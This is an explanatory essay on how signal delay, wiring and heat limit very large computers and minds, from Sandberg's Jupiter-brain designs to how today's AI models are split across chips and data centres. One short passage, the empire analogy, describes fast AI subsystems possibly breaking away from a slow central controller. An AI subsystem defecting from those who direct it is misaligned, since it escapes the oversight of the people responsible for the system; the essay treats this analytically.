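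Chronos is a ball of quark matter, the extremely dense material that may exist inside neutron stars. Its builders make it by collapsing a cluster of stars to a radius of 100 kilometres. Its elements switch at the speed of nuclear reactions, about once every 10⁻²⁴ seconds.

| Design | Radius | Step | Typical delay | Delay ratio | Delay if each step took one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeus | 9,000 km | 10⁻¹² s | 0.04 s | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 1,300 years |
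| Uranos | 150 million km | 10⁻¹² s | 660 s | 7 × 10¹⁴ | 21 million years |
| Chronos | 100 km | 10⁻²⁴ s | 0.0003 s | 3 × 10²⁰ | 10 trillion years |

Chronos is the smallest and densest of the three, and measured in its own steps it is by far the most divided. Its distances are about a hundred times shorter than those in Zeus, but its steps are a trillion times faster. Packing the same elements more tightly always lowers the delay ratio. Moving to a denser kind of matter can raise it, because the elements speed up by more than the machine shrinks. (Lloyd's one-litre computer had a ratio in the billions for the same reason.)

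Chronos could not exist as Sandberg described it. By the review's formula, its core of 5 × 10³⁵ kilograms would become a black hole at any radius below about 740,000 kilometres. Sandberg relied on rapid rotation to hold the core up, but rotation can at most halve a black hole's radius. The comparison still holds for objects that exist. A neutron star with a radius of ten kilometres and the same nuclear step would have a ratio of about 3 × 10¹⁹, tens of thousands of times that of Uranos.

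To someone outside, the order would be reversed. A signal can cross Chronos in under a millisecond, Zeus in 0.06 seconds and Uranos in about a quarter of an hour. Chronos could use every part of itself to answer a person's question, with no noticeable pause. So a high delay ratio alone gives a part no reason to act before it hears from the others.

### Why long wires fill the interior

Distance makes the parts wait for each other, and the links between them also take up room. Sandberg divided Zeus into nodes 0.3 millimetres wide, the size at which a single node has a delay ratio of 1. Each node has *k* links to other nodes. Most go to neighbours, but a small fraction *p* go to distant parts of the machine. This is a "small-world" network, in which a few long links are enough to connect any two nodes through a short chain of others.

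If there are *N* nodes, there are *kN*/2 links, because each link joins two nodes, and *pkN*/2 of them are long. A long link has an average length of 1.33*r*, where *r* is the radius of the machine. If each one has a cross-section *a*, their total volume is

*V* = *a* × 1.33*r* × *pkN*/2

At a constant density of nodes, *N* grows as *r*³, so the wiring grows as *r*⁴, while the ball's volume grows only as *r*³. Doubling the radius gives eight times as many nodes but requires sixteen times as much long-distance wiring, so at some size the wires no longer fit between the nodes.

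Sandberg assumed 100 links per node, with one in a hundred of them long, and wires a tenth of a micrometre across. For Zeus, the long wires then need 6 × 10⁻⁸ cubic metres per node, about 2,200 times the volume of the node itself. The interior is therefore almost entirely wire, and the nodes form a layer on the surface only 1,350 metres thick, much like the cortex of a brain. This also simplifies cooling, if most of the heat comes from the nodes. (Sandberg gave Zeus 5 × 10³⁷ nodes, but a layer of that thickness has room for only about 5 × 10²⁸.)

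Under the same assumptions, wires and nodes take up equal space in a ball about four kilometres in radius, so wiring is not a problem for a machine the size of a building. In much larger machines, each node needs wiring in proportion to *r*, so the number of nodes can grow only as *r*², and the layer of nodes stays 1,350 metres thick however big the ball becomes. Heat also limits irreversible computers to *r*² growth, but a machine like Zeus would still face the wiring limit if it used reversible circuits.

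If every node had a direct link to every other, the number of links would grow as *r*⁶. The argument that a large system must break up into independent agents is based on that kind of wiring. Zeus lacks nearly all of those links, but a message can still get from any node to any other.

### Speed against size

A human mind needs a few hundred milliseconds to act as a whole. Taking 100 milliseconds as a round figure, light travels 30,000 kilometres in that time, so Sandberg concluded that a human-like mind running at normal speed could spread over that distance before delays began to slow it down. This is more than twice the diameter of the Earth. If the mind runs faster, the distance shrinks in proportion:

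greatest size = speed of light × 0.1 s ÷ speed-up

| Speed compared with a human mind | Time to act as a whole | Greatest size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 ms | 30,000 km |
| 1,000 | 0.1 ms | 30 km |
| 1 million | 100 ns | 30 m |
| 1 billion | 0.1 ns | 3 cm |

These sizes allow time for a signal to cross only once. If a reply is needed, the sizes halve, and fibre reduces them by another 30%, so a mind running a million times faster than a human one would have to fit within about ten metres.

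Suppose a mind already fills the largest space that signal delays allow, and its designer wants it to run ten times faster. It must then perform ten times as many operations per second in a thousandth of the volume, so each litre must perform ten thousand times as many. Without more efficient hardware, each litre also gives off ten thousand times as much heat. A mind that is both large and fast therefore soon runs into the limits on density.

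But a physically small mind could speed up a great deal. A signal crosses a ten-metre room in 33 nanoseconds, one three-millionth of the 100 milliseconds a human mind takes to act as a whole. If efficient chips made a superintelligence small enough to fit in that room, it could in principle bring all its information together millions of times faster than a person can, even with a delay ratio of 67.

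Very quick thoughts also have to draw on less data. Sandberg points out in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2019) that a calculation can use only data within the distance light can travel before it ends. That distance is about 30 centimetres for a nanosecond and 300 nanometres for a femtosecond. Making the calculation a million times shorter cuts the volume within reach, and so the available memory, by a factor of 10¹⁸.

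### Small, slow or layered

A designer who wants more computing than fits within these distances has to make a trade-off, such as keeping the machine compact and accepting less power. Curtis and colleagues describe this option for computers around a black hole, where a single ring of machines in low orbit would have short delays but catch only a small part of the available energy.

The designer could instead make the machine large and let it think slowly. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) considers civilisations that postpone most of their computing until the universe is much colder, when erasing a bit takes less energy. Whether they would then have to think slowly depends on what they value. A civilisation that values many separate pleasant experiences can produce them everywhere at once. One that has to update its entire state before taking the next step must wait for signals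 to cross it. In the paper's example of a civilisation 50 megaparsecs in radius, a crossing takes light more than 300 million years. Even so, if matter lasts for 10³⁴ years, there is time for some 10²⁵ crossings, so thinking slowly is little disadvantage when nothing outside requires a quick response.

The remaining option is to run different parts of the thinking at different speeds. Curtis and colleagues expect a large swarm to need several "rates of cognition". Fast controllers would manage nearby equipment, a few coordinators would manage each ring of machines, and one very slow process would integrate the whole swarm. Over time, the slow layers would shape the goals and incentives of the fast ones. Work with many sequential steps could go to a few compact, heavily cooled machines, with power beamed in from the rest of the swarm. How much of a superintelligence's work would need these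 machines depends on how well the work can be divided.

Sandberg's main reply to the claim that delay breaks up a large mind is that the mind could be organized in layers. The highest level would be slow, but this would matter little because the faster levels below it would do most of the processing. People feel that they consciously decide on actions that lower-level systems began several hundred milliseconds earlier, and Sandberg suggested that the top level of a much larger mind could likewise feel that it was acting in real time.

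### How far the brain analogy carries

Brains face the same wiring problem as Zeus. Hofman reports that white matter (the long insulated fibres) has grown during evolution as the 4/3 power of grey matter (the neurons and their local connections). Sandberg's formula gives the same exponent, because the long wires grow as *r*⁴ and the nodes as *r*³.

The agreement may be partly luck, since real brains depart from the formula in two ways that have opposite effects. Large brains have a few extra-thick fibres, which carry signals faster but take up more space. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* found fibres up to 9 micrometres thick in human brains and 6.5 in a macaque. Larger brains also have relatively fewer long-range connections and more clustering among neighbours, according to *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity*, which compared 14 primate species whose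 brains differ up to 350-fold in size.

These savings are limited. White matter makes up about 9% of the brain in pygmy marmosets and 35% in humans, and Hofman's model predicts about half for a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres. In the same model, processing capacity peaks at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the present human size, and further growth makes the brain less efficient. Modules and folding help keep the connections short. Hofman estimates that each module of the human cortex connects directly to about a thousand others, and that a signal needs about two steps on average to get from one module to another.

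Some evidence suggests that delay also makes brain regions more specialised. In the 1990s the neuroscientist James Ringo suggested that large brains keep urgent tasks within one hemisphere because signals take too long to cross to the other. Hänggi, Jäncke and colleagues found in *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size* that larger human brains do favour connections within a hemisphere over connections between the two.

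Ocklenburg and colleagues tested Ringo's idea on 28 mammal species, using preference for one paw or hand as the measure of specialisation. If Ringo was right, species with larger brains should have fewer individuals with no preference, but brain size made no significant difference to how many there were. Larger-brained species did have more right-handers and fewer left-handers, which the theory does not explain. Handedness is only one kind of specialisation, so this is fairly weak evidence against Ringo.

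So brains support the claim that a growing network can become more modular and still control one body. They are much less informative about machines like Zeus, mainly because the range of speeds is so different. A whole human brain acts a few hundred times more slowly than a single neuron, whereas a signal takes forty billion steps to cross Zeus. If each layer ran a hundred times more slowly than the one below, Zeus would need five or six layers above its basic elements, while the human brain is evidence for one or two. If the fastest step took a second, Zeus's layers would take a step every two minutes, three hours, twelve days, three years and three centuries, and the top one would be slower still.

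Human institutions change at a wider range of speeds. Sandberg's 2019 paper mentions constitutions, which change slowly and underlie faster-changing laws, policies, social norms and fashions. The arrangement works only while each layer can keep track of the next. Sandberg suggested that this may have broken down before the financial crisis, when regulators did not understand the new financial products banks were trading.

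The parts of Zeus would also be far more capable than the parts of a brain. At Sandberg's figure for molecular memory, 5 × 10²¹ bits per cubic centimetre, a node 0.3 millimetres wide could store about 10¹⁷ bits. Hofman puts the capacity of the human brain at 1.25 × 10¹² bytes, or 10¹³ bits, so each node could hold more than ten thousand times as much information as a brain. Estimates for the brain vary widely, and storage capacity alone does not make a system intelligent. Still, a node of Zeus might be able to run a complete mind, whereas a brain module cannot do much on its own.

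Sandberg also pointed out that people still feel like one person after surgeons cut the main bundle of fibres between the two hemispheres. That feeling is weak evidence of real unity, because people readily credit the conscious mind with what other systems do. The top layer of a giant machine might feel equally unified while having little control over the layers below.

### When computing speeds up and signals do not

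In the 2019 paper, Sandberg estimated that computers switch about five orders of magnitude more slowly than ordinary matter allows. Signals cannot speed up nearly as much, because radio signals already travel at almost the speed of light and signals in fibre at about 70% of it. Faster processors will therefore raise the delay ratio of any network that stays the same size. If processors became a thousand times faster, two computers on opposite sides of the Earth would be 190 billion cycles apart instead of 190 million. Bandwidth can still grow a great deal, but it has grown slightly more slowly than computing power. Computers can thus produce data faster than they can send it, which is a reason to keep the data, and the work that depends on it, in one place.

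Sensors also limit how much information a system can gather in a short time. If a detector receives a million photons per second and takes a thousand readings per second, each reading collects about a thousand photons, with a random variation of about 3%. At a million readings per second, each reading collects one photon on average, and more than a third collect none. A faster processor cannot change this, so a system that reacts sooner has to act on less certain information. Sandberg suggested that the real limit on the speed of decisions may be how much uncertainty is acceptable.

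Physical action is slow too, which weakens the case for parts that act alone. A processor running at two billion cycles per second goes through 200 million cycles in the tenth of a second that a robot arm might take to respond. In that time, a signal can travel through 10,000 kilometres of fibre and back, so a system spanning a continent could consult all its parts about each movement of the arm and lose very little time.

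A system with fast competitors does not have that time. In share trading, delays fell from seconds around 2000 to milliseconds by 2010. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a program that must respond within one millisecond cannot get advice in time from a computer more than 150 kilometres away. It must act on what it knows locally or on instructions it received earlier. Late advice can even do harm, just as a helmsman who reacts too slowly keeps oversteering and makes the boat swing from side to side.

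Sandberg compared large organisations with empires. An emperor cannot hold a distant province if the army takes longer to arrive than the rebels need to dig in, so emperors usually give local governors the power to respond. When local computing speeds up and communication does not, the centre has to hand over more power. Sandberg expected that some subsystems would then have an incentive to break away, because the slow centre was holding them back. Delay alone explains why governors need power, but a rebellion also requires a governor whose goals differ from the emperor's.

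## How much of the work can be divided

A high delay ratio matters only when the work repeatedly needs results from far away. A thousand teachers, each in a different town, can mark exam papers as fast as they could in one hall, apart from the time it takes to mail the papers out and back. A choir spread over the same towns could not keep time, because the singers need to hear each other continuously.

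Even work that constantly needs distant data can keep every processor busy if each has other tasks to do while it waits. Zinoviev (2011), in *Parametric Estimation of the Ultimate Size of Hypercomputers*, analysed a design with 50,000 processors running at 20 billion cycles per second, in a ball about ten metres wide. Each memory request passes through a 16-stage network, and the reply arrives about 70,000 cycles later. A processor that switches tasks whenever it has to wait therefore needs about 70,000 tasks on hand, and the whole machine needs about 3.5 billion. These numbers are close to a worst case, because Zinoviev assumed that every request goes to a random place in memory.

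The machine's width grows as the square root of its performance, whether heat or wiring sets the size. A machine with a hundred times as many processors would be ten times as wide, so each processor would need ten times as many tasks to stay busy while it waits for signals. Switching between tasks also doesn't finish any one of them sooner, so it doesn't help a system with a single urgent question.

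### Fixed jobs and growing jobs

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out how quickly the serial part of a job comes to dominate. Suppose a fraction *s* of the time on one processor goes to serial work, and the rest divides perfectly among *N* processors. Amdahl's law is then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

If a job takes 100 hours on one processor, 5 of those hours might be serial work that can't be divided. A thousand processors would finish the other 95 hours of work in under six minutes, but the serial work would still take 5 hours, so the whole job would run only 19.6 times faster. With a million processors, it would run just under 20 times faster.

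John Gustafson replied in 1988 that people with a bigger machine usually take on a bigger job. Gustafson's law starts from the time the job takes on the parallel machine and asks how long one processor would have needed:

scaled speed-up = *s* + (1 − *s*)*N*

Here *s* is the serial share of the time on the parallel machine. If a thousand processors finish a job in 100 hours, and 5 of those hours are serial, one processor would need 5 + 95,000 hours for the same job, so the speed-up is about 950.

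The two laws give different impressions because "5% serial" refers to different totals. In Gustafson's example, the serial work is only 0.005% of what a single processor would have to do, and Amdahl's formula with that figure also gives a speedup of 950. Amdahl's law is the better guide when the job is fixed, such as finding a vaccine before an epidemic spreads, because the serial part soon limits the speedup. Gustafson's is better when the job can grow. For example, a system that wants to learn as much biology as it can in a year can always use more processors.

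Both laws treat the serial fraction as a property of the job. Karp, Jansson and colleagues (2024), in *Supercomputers as a Continuous Medium*, derived them from a model in which the serial part is the time signals need to cross the machine. That time grows with the machine, so adding processors can eventually make a fixed job slower.

### What distance costs a divisible job

A limit that takes distance into account comes from Fisher (1988), in *Your favorite parallel algorithms might not be as fast as you think*. Imagine processors of a fixed size that fill space evenly, and let a signal travel from one to the next in one step. After *t* steps, a result can depend only on processors within a distance of about *t*. In *d* dimensions there are about *t*^*d* of them, and each has done at most *t* steps. So at most about *t*^(*d*+1) steps can have contributed to the result, and a task of *T*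 steps needs

time ≥ about *T*^(1/(*d*+1))

The data must fit in the same region. With *I* inputs and *K* outputs, the time is also at least about *I*^(1/*d*) and *K*^(1/*d*), and the largest of the three lower bounds is the binding one.

In three dimensions, a task of 10²⁴ steps therefore takes at least about 10⁶ time steps. If each step lasts half a nanosecond, a single processor would need 16 million years. A parallel machine with one processor in every 15-centimetre cube, the distance light travels in one step, would need at least half a millisecond and would be a ball roughly 150 kilometres in radius. Packing ten thousand processors into each cube would cut the minimum time by a factor of only ten, because that time is inversely proportional to the fourth root of processor density.

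Fisher's bound doesn't account for heat. An irreversible machine's speed can grow only with its surface area, because its heat must leave through the surface. A ball of radius *t* can therefore do only about *t*² steps per unit of time, or *t*³ steps over a time *t*, so the task needs a time of at least about *T*^(1/3), which is 10⁸ steps in the example. The time for Earley's best reversible machine, whose speed grows as the square root of area times volume, falls between this limit and Fisher's.

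| Machine | Steps done in time *t* | Least time for *T* steps | For 10²⁴ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, signal delay only | *t*⁴ | *T*^(1/4) | 10⁶ |
| Ball, best reversible design | *t*^3.5 | *T*^(2/7) | 7 × 10⁶ |
| Ball, heat leaves through the surface | *t*³ | *T*^(1/3) | 10⁸ |
| Flat sheet, signal delay only | *t*³ | *T*^(1/3) | 10⁸ |

The last two rows match because a heat-limited ball can compute only as much as its surface allows. Markov used the difference between the flat sheet and the first ball to judge three-dimensional chips. Stacking layers can shorten a computation from time *t* to *t*^(3/4), but only if engineers can add layers without limit.

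All these figures leave out constant factors, so they describe how machines scale, not how fast a particular one will run. They also apply to a single result that draws on all the work. If a million people ask separate questions, the answers do not need to be combined, and each question has its own, much smaller *T*.

Fisher's example was the ordinary method of multiplying two matrices (square tables of numbers) with *n* rows each. It takes about *n*³ steps, so in three dimensions it needs at least *n*^(3/4) units of time, which is 10⁶ for a hundred million rows. *Open No More* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that an OpenAI system found a method in October 2026 that takes only about *n*^2.25 steps. This lowers Fisher's bound based on steps to about 32,000 for the same matrices. But the two matrices contain 2 × 10¹⁶ numbers, so the bound based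 on inputs is about 270,000. The space the data takes up is now the tighter limit, and a better multiplication method can't remove it.

*Realizable Circuit Complexity* (Prada and Mali, 2025) extends this reasoning to the rate at which information can enter a circuit. It defines a family of problem classes, one for each number of dimensions *d*, for circuits that have to fit into real space. A circuit that runs for *t* parallel steps can occupy a volume of at most about *t*^*d*, and at most about *t*^(*d*−1) bits can cross its surface per unit of time. In three dimensions, *t* parallel steps can therefore replace at most about *t*³ sequential ones, the same exponent as for heat.

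If *n* bits of new information all have to be inside the machine at once, the minimum time in three dimensions is about *n*^(1/2), compared with *n*^(1/3) under Fisher's bound. This stricter limit applies to a machine that takes in data from the world, but not to one that already stores its data. Prada and Mali concluded that no machine can keep up with a steady stream of incompressible input if the processing takes more than about *n*^(3/2) steps. Comparing every item with every other takes about *n*² steps, so a large enough machine could not do this for all its input. It would have to summarise or discard some of the input near where it arrived.

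### Short routes need long wires

Vitanyi (1987) showed in *Locality, Communication, and Interconnect Length in Multicomputers* that a better network can do little to reduce these delays, even if its wires take up no room and can pass through one another. The result therefore also holds for laser links through empty space, which would avoid the problem of wires filling the interior of a machine like Zeus.

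One popular design of the time was the hypercube. Each processor has a number written in binary, and a wire joins any two processors whose numbers differ in one digit. With a billion processors the numbers have 30 digits, so a message never needs more than 30 hops. Vitanyi proved that for any network in which all the links play equivalent roles, the average wire is at least

7*R*/16*D*

where *R* is the radius of the ball the processors fill and *D* is the largest number of hops between any two. For the billion-processor hypercube, the average wire is at least 9 processor widths long. With a billion billion processors the number of hops only doubles to 60, but the average wire is at least 4,700 widths.

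If every processor has a direct wire to every other, as assumed in the federation argument, *D* is 1 and the formula gives an average wire length of at least 7/16 of the machine's radius. The actual average in an evenly filled ball is slightly more than the radius. A mesh, at the other extreme, joins each processor only to its nearest neighbours. Its wires stay short at any size, but a message to the far side needs many hops. Vitanyi thought meshes might be the final answer for extremely large machines. A branching tree also has short wires on average, because most of its links are near the tips, but all messages between its two halves must pass through the root.

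Building in three dimensions does help, because the wires can be shorter. According to *Fine-Grained Computation in 3-Space* (2024), a network of *N* processors with a few links each may need wires about *N* units long on a flat surface, but only about √*N* in a solid block. For a million processors, that is a thousand units instead of a million.

A designer can choose few hops or short wires, but distance sets the delay either way. A very large machine therefore runs best on work in which each part communicates mostly with its neighbours. This favours a mesh of connected local regions over a population of isolated ones.

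### Denser hardware, smaller machines

Karp and colleagues modeled the effect of much denser hardware on three common types of calculation. In their model, processing power and memory are spread evenly through space, and the total time is the sum of the time spent fetching data from outside memory, doing the arithmetic, and sending signals across the region in use. A larger region shortens the first two and lengthens the third. Each job therefore has a best region size, and a small job runs fastest on a small part of the machine.

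They applied this to a flat computer made of Nvidia A100 chips laid edge to edge, with signals travelling at the speed of light. The conjugate gradient method solves large sets of equations by repeatedly improving a guess, and each round needs a sum over the whole region. The fast Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and every output depends on every input. Making the hardware a billion times denser sped up each method by not much more than a factor of a thousand.

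The figure follows from the model's geometry. On a flat machine, the shortest running time is inversely proportional to the cube root of the density, so a billionfold increase in density makes the running time a thousand times shorter and the best region a thousand times narrower. (For a solid block, it is the fourth root, as in Fisher's bound.) Most of the gain in density therefore goes into shrinking the space that a tightly connected calculation needs.

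Only matrix multiplication kept improving. With a good layout, each number in the answer needs data from only 1/*n* of the region, so very little data has to travel far. This matters for AI because most of the arithmetic in today's neural networks is matrix multiplication.

The model's limit is optimistic because it ignores network congestion and the space that cooling needs. Karp and colleagues estimated that messages in current supercomputers effectively travel at about a million metres per second, some 300 times slower than light. Engineers would therefore have to remove a good deal of delay to reach the model's limit.

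### Problems that may not divide at all

The bounds so far apply to every task, however well it divides. Some tasks may also divide badly for reasons unrelated to physics. Computer scientists use P for the problems that one processor can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input size. P includes a class called NC, the problems that many processors working in parallel can solve much faster. For these problems, the time grows no faster than some power of the logarithm of the input size, and the number of processors grows no faster than some power of the input size itself. Sorting a list and multiplying matrices are both in NC.

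Nobody knows whether NC contains all of P. The usual candidate for a problem in P but outside NC is working out the output of a circuit of logic gates from its wiring and inputs. An NC method for this problem would yield one for every problem in P. Most researchers expect that no such method exists, but in 2014 Markov listed P ≠ NC among the limits that nobody had proved.

AI systems settled several related questions in 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the exponential time hypothesis in October. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, a basic logic puzzle, takes exponential time to solve. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both companies proved an algebraic relative of the P versus NP conjecture in November, though P versus NP itself was still open on 24 November. None of these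 results decides NC versus P, which also appears to be open as of early December 2026. But many researchers had relied on the exponential time hypothesis for decades, so its refutation makes wide belief that P ≠ NC weaker evidence than it seemed a year ago.

The answer would matter less for a physical machine than the question's fame suggests. The definition of NC assumes that a signal can reach any processor in one step. Vitanyi pointed out that *n*^*a* processors fill a ball whose radius grows as *n*^(*a*/3), so the time must grow at least that fast too. With a million inputs and a trillion processors, an NC method might need only 20 rounds, but the ball is more than 10,000 processors wide. Prada and Mali showed that their classes become NC only as the number of dimensions goes to infinity.

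In physical space, parallel computing can at best reduce *T* steps to some root of *T*. A proof that P ≠ NC would show that the hardest problems in P can't be reduced to a power of log *T* steps, which physics already rules out for large problems. It would not settle whether those problems allow the smaller speedups that physics permits.

Wei (2026), in *Intrinsic Sequentiality in P*, describes a task in which a single token must pass through *N* relay stations in order, like a parcel going from country to city to street. The token cannot be copied, and its next destination becomes known only when it reaches a station. Wei proved that the task takes time proportional to *N* even with unlimited processors, and that no NC circuit can carry it out.

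The proof depends on the rules of the task. The token has only a fixed number of possible states, so a computer that holds the whole address could work out in advance what each stretch of the route does to every state. It could then combine these results in pairs, combine the pairs, and so on, computing the outcome of a million handovers in about 20 rounds. Wei's rules don't allow this shortcut because they require the token to make the journey, even if its final state can be predicted correctly. The result therefore leaves open whether NC equals P. It does describe a real delay, since delivering a parcel takes longer than predicting that it will arrive.

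### Which kinds of thinking divide

Searching is the easiest work to divide. To find a passage in a library, a million processors can each search a millionth of it, and only the one that finds the passage has to send back a result. Repeated attempts at a hard problem also divide well. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* succeeds is 1 − 0.99^*N*, which is 63% for a hundred attempts and 99% for 459. Running the attempts in parallel takes no longer than running one, but it can't shorten the time a single attempt takes.

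OpenAI's October results show how useful this can be. The system solved 372 open problems, under a tenth of those it was given, and failing on one problem did not delay work on the others. But the formula overestimates the benefit when the attempts share a weakness. If a thousand copies of one system all overlook the same idea, running them may achieve little more than running one.

Long chains of reasoning are harder to judge because a chain can look more serial than it is. Wei states that parallel work cannot shorten pointer chasing, in which each step gives the next place to look, but that depends on the chain. If a thousand numbered lockers each contain the number of another, one person following the trail for a thousand steps must open a thousand lockers in turn.

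If there is a person at every locker, they can work in rounds. In each round, everyone asks the person at the locker they point to where that person points, then points there instead. After one round everyone knows where two steps lead, after two rounds four, and after ten rounds 1,024. The group does about ten times as much total work as one person would alone, but finishes in about a hundredth of the rounds.

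The trick fails when there are too many possible positions to list. If each step is a new calculation with more possible results than there are atoms to store them, nobody can prepare for every result, and no general shortcut is known.

Many people can check a thousand-line proof at once, because each line has to follow only from earlier lines, which are already written. Finding the proof is more serial, since the result of one step often suggests what to try next. Mathematicians partly get around this by guessing the intermediate results first. Once someone has written down ten lemmas that would together prove a theorem, ten groups can work on them separately, although a false lemma may waste the work of several groups.

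Planning with feedback is the hardest kind of work to do in parallel. Suppose a research programme needs ten experiments in a row, each takes a month, and each has two possible outcomes that determine the next experiment. Running them in order takes ten months. To finish in one month, the researchers would have to run every experiment that might be needed at the same time, which is 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512, or 1,023 experiments. With twenty rounds, the number passes a million. This approach also works only if the researchers can set up later experiments without materials produced by earlier ones. In negotiations with other people or moves against an opponent, it is rarely possible to prepare every branch in this way.

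A compact machine is better suited to calculations that must be done one step at a time. Ten years of one person's thinking, at ten thoughts per second, is about three billion thoughts in a row. If a signal had to cross a ten-metre room once per thought, at 33 nanoseconds a crossing, the crossings would take less than two minutes in total. Between opposite sides of the Earth, at 95 milliseconds each, they would take nine and a half years. A well-designed superintelligence would therefore keep each long chain of thought inside one small region and use distant regions for separate chains. Those regions could work for long periods without communicating because their tasks would not require it.

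## How today's AI systems are spread over chips, sites and copies

Engineers already keep the tightly connected parts of an AI system close together. A large language model usually answers a question using the chips of one server or one rack (a cabinet of servers). Other copies of the model answer other people's questions in other racks, often in other countries, without exchanging anything. Present systems are therefore spread out at every scale, but only some of their parts have to wait for data from each other.

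### One model in one rack

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers its developers adjust in training. A trillion parameters at one byte each fill a terabyte. One of Nvidia's Blackwell chips has less than 200 gigabytes of fast memory, so a model of that size needs at least six chips to hold it. The model writes one token at a time. Each token passes through perhaps a hundred layers, and each layer multiplies its input by large matrices of parameters. The layers have to run in order because each works on the output of the one before, and the next token cannot start until the last layer has finished.

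In tensor parallelism, several chips share every layer. Each chip holds a slice of each weight matrix and computes part of every sum, and the chips then add their parts in an exchange called an all-reduce. None can start the next layer until the totals arrive. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives about 10 microseconds as a typical time for an all-reduce among eight chips in one server. At that speed, a model with 100 layers and two exchanges per layer spends 2 milliseconds per token on exchanges, so it could generate at most 500 tokens per second even if the arithmetic took no time.

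In pipeline parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a run of consecutive layers and passes its output to the chip or group that holds the next run. This method requires communication only between consecutive runs.

The choice matters a great deal when the chips are far apart. Suppose half of them are in a city 1,000 kilometres away, which a signal through fibre takes 4.8 milliseconds to reach. If every layer is split between the two cities, the 200 exchanges take almost a second per token. If one city holds the first fifty layers and the other holds the last fifty, each token needs only one crossing in each direction, which takes under 10 milliseconds. The same model on the same chips would produce about one token per second in the first arrangement and up to a hundred in the second.

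The speed of light explains very little of the delay inside a rack. Light covers two metres in about 7 nanoseconds, while the all-reduce takes about 1,500 times as long. Switches, memory and software account for nearly all of that time, and better designs could make them faster.

### Power and distance

A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws about 120 kilowatts, or roughly 75 watts per litre of cabinet. A gigawatt could run about 8,300 of these racks, with 600,000 chips, if none of the power went to cooling. Packed together without gaps, the racks would form a cube only 24 metres wide, which light crosses in 80 nanoseconds. Nobody could cool or repair such a cube, and a real site also needs aisles, pipes and transformers, so the chips are spread over several buildings.

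*ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden et al., 2026) describes how Meta connects its training chips. Each building contains several zones, which are large groups of racks, and fast links join the buildings. The last column below shows how long light in fibre would take to cover the distance.

| Link | Distance | Delay in practice | Light in fibre alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight chips in one server | about 1 m | about 10 µs for an all-reduce | 0.005 µs |
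| Between zones | about 5 km | 20–30 µs | 24 µs |
| Between buildings | 10–100 km | 50 µs or more | 48–480 µs |
| Between regions | 200 km or more | up to several ms | 950 µs or more |

When buildings are more than a few kilometres apart, the travel time of light accounts for most of the delay between them, so better switches can do little to reduce it. Li and colleagues explain that the buildings are this far apart because no single location can supply enough electricity for hundreds of thousands of chips working in step. Power, grid connections and cooling therefore determine where the buildings go.

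Bandwidth also falls with distance, mainly because of cost. A Blackwell chip can send about 7,200 gigabits per second to the other chips in its rack. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated 1,000 kilometres of standard fibre in which one wavelength of light carries about 830 gigabits per second, so one chip could fill almost nine wavelengths. A company can lay more fibre, but giving every chip its full speed over long distances is rarely worth the cost. The links between Meta's buildings carry between a third and an eighth of what the chips could send if they all transmitted at once.

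Data centres in orbit would not be limited by the electricity grid, but they would have to radiate all their heat. A flat panel at 300 kelvin that radiates from both sides loses about 920 watts per square metre, so a 120-kilowatt rack would need about 130 square metres of panel and a gigawatt would need more than a square kilometre. Heat absorbed from the Sun and the Earth would increase these areas. From an altitude of 600 kilometres, a signal takes at least 2 milliseconds to reach the ground. Between satellites a kilometre apart, it takes 3.3 microseconds, which is less than the delay between two of Meta's zones.

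### Dividing a training run

Training takes far more computing than answering one question, so it uses many more chips at once. In each step, the model predicts each next token in a large batch of text. The software then works backwards through the layers to calculate the gradient, which is used to determine how each parameter should change to reduce the errors. It adjusts all the parameters slightly and moves on to the next batch.

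In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch of text. The groups then average their gradients so that every copy makes the same update. This exchange happens once per step, but it is large. According to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, each group must receive about two numbers for every parameter in the model. The exchange can begin before the step is over, because the gradients for the last layers are ready first and can be sent while the chips calculate the rest.

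Pipelines have a different problem in training, which is that most of the chips can end up idle. If a whole batch goes through eight stages in one piece, only one stage works at a time and the chips are idle seven-eighths of the time. Engineers therefore cut the batch into *m* smaller pieces that follow each other through the *N* stages. The idle share is then

(*N* − 1) ÷ (*N* − 1 + *m*)

With eight stages and 56 pieces, each stage is idle 7/63 of the time, or 11%. Newer schedules fill even these gaps by postponing calculations that no other stage is waiting for.

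Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Different chips can hold different experts, which adds another kind of traffic between chips as tokens travel to their experts and back.

Meta assigns each method to a type of link according to how much delay the method tolerates. Tensor and expert parallelism stay inside a zone, pipeline parallelism runs between zones, and data parallelism runs between buildings. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 chips in several. Only 11.3% of the traffic in the larger setup travels between buildings, and 99% of those messages arrive within about 85 microseconds, compared with 40 within a building.

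Whether data parallelism or the pipeline should run over the slow links depends on the model. Li and colleagues tested both on links that carried a sixteenth of the chips' full traffic. For an ordinary model with 17 billion parameters, running data parallelism over the slow links was 28% faster. For a 40-billion-parameter model with 128 experts, running the pipeline over them was 49% faster, because adding experts enlarges the gradients but not the messages between pipeline stages. Changing a model's design can therefore help with a slow link as much as adding a good deal of fibre.

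### How latency caps a training run

A run that must finish by a certain date can take only so many steps, and each step has to wait for a chain of exchanges that no number of extra chips can shorten. This is Amdahl's law applied to training. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated the limit in 2024 for a run of three months:

1. Each matrix multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, counting the exchange that goes with it. Each of 100 layers needs two multiplications forwards and the equivalent of two in sequence backwards, so one training step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
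2. Three months therefore have room for about 2.2 billion steps.
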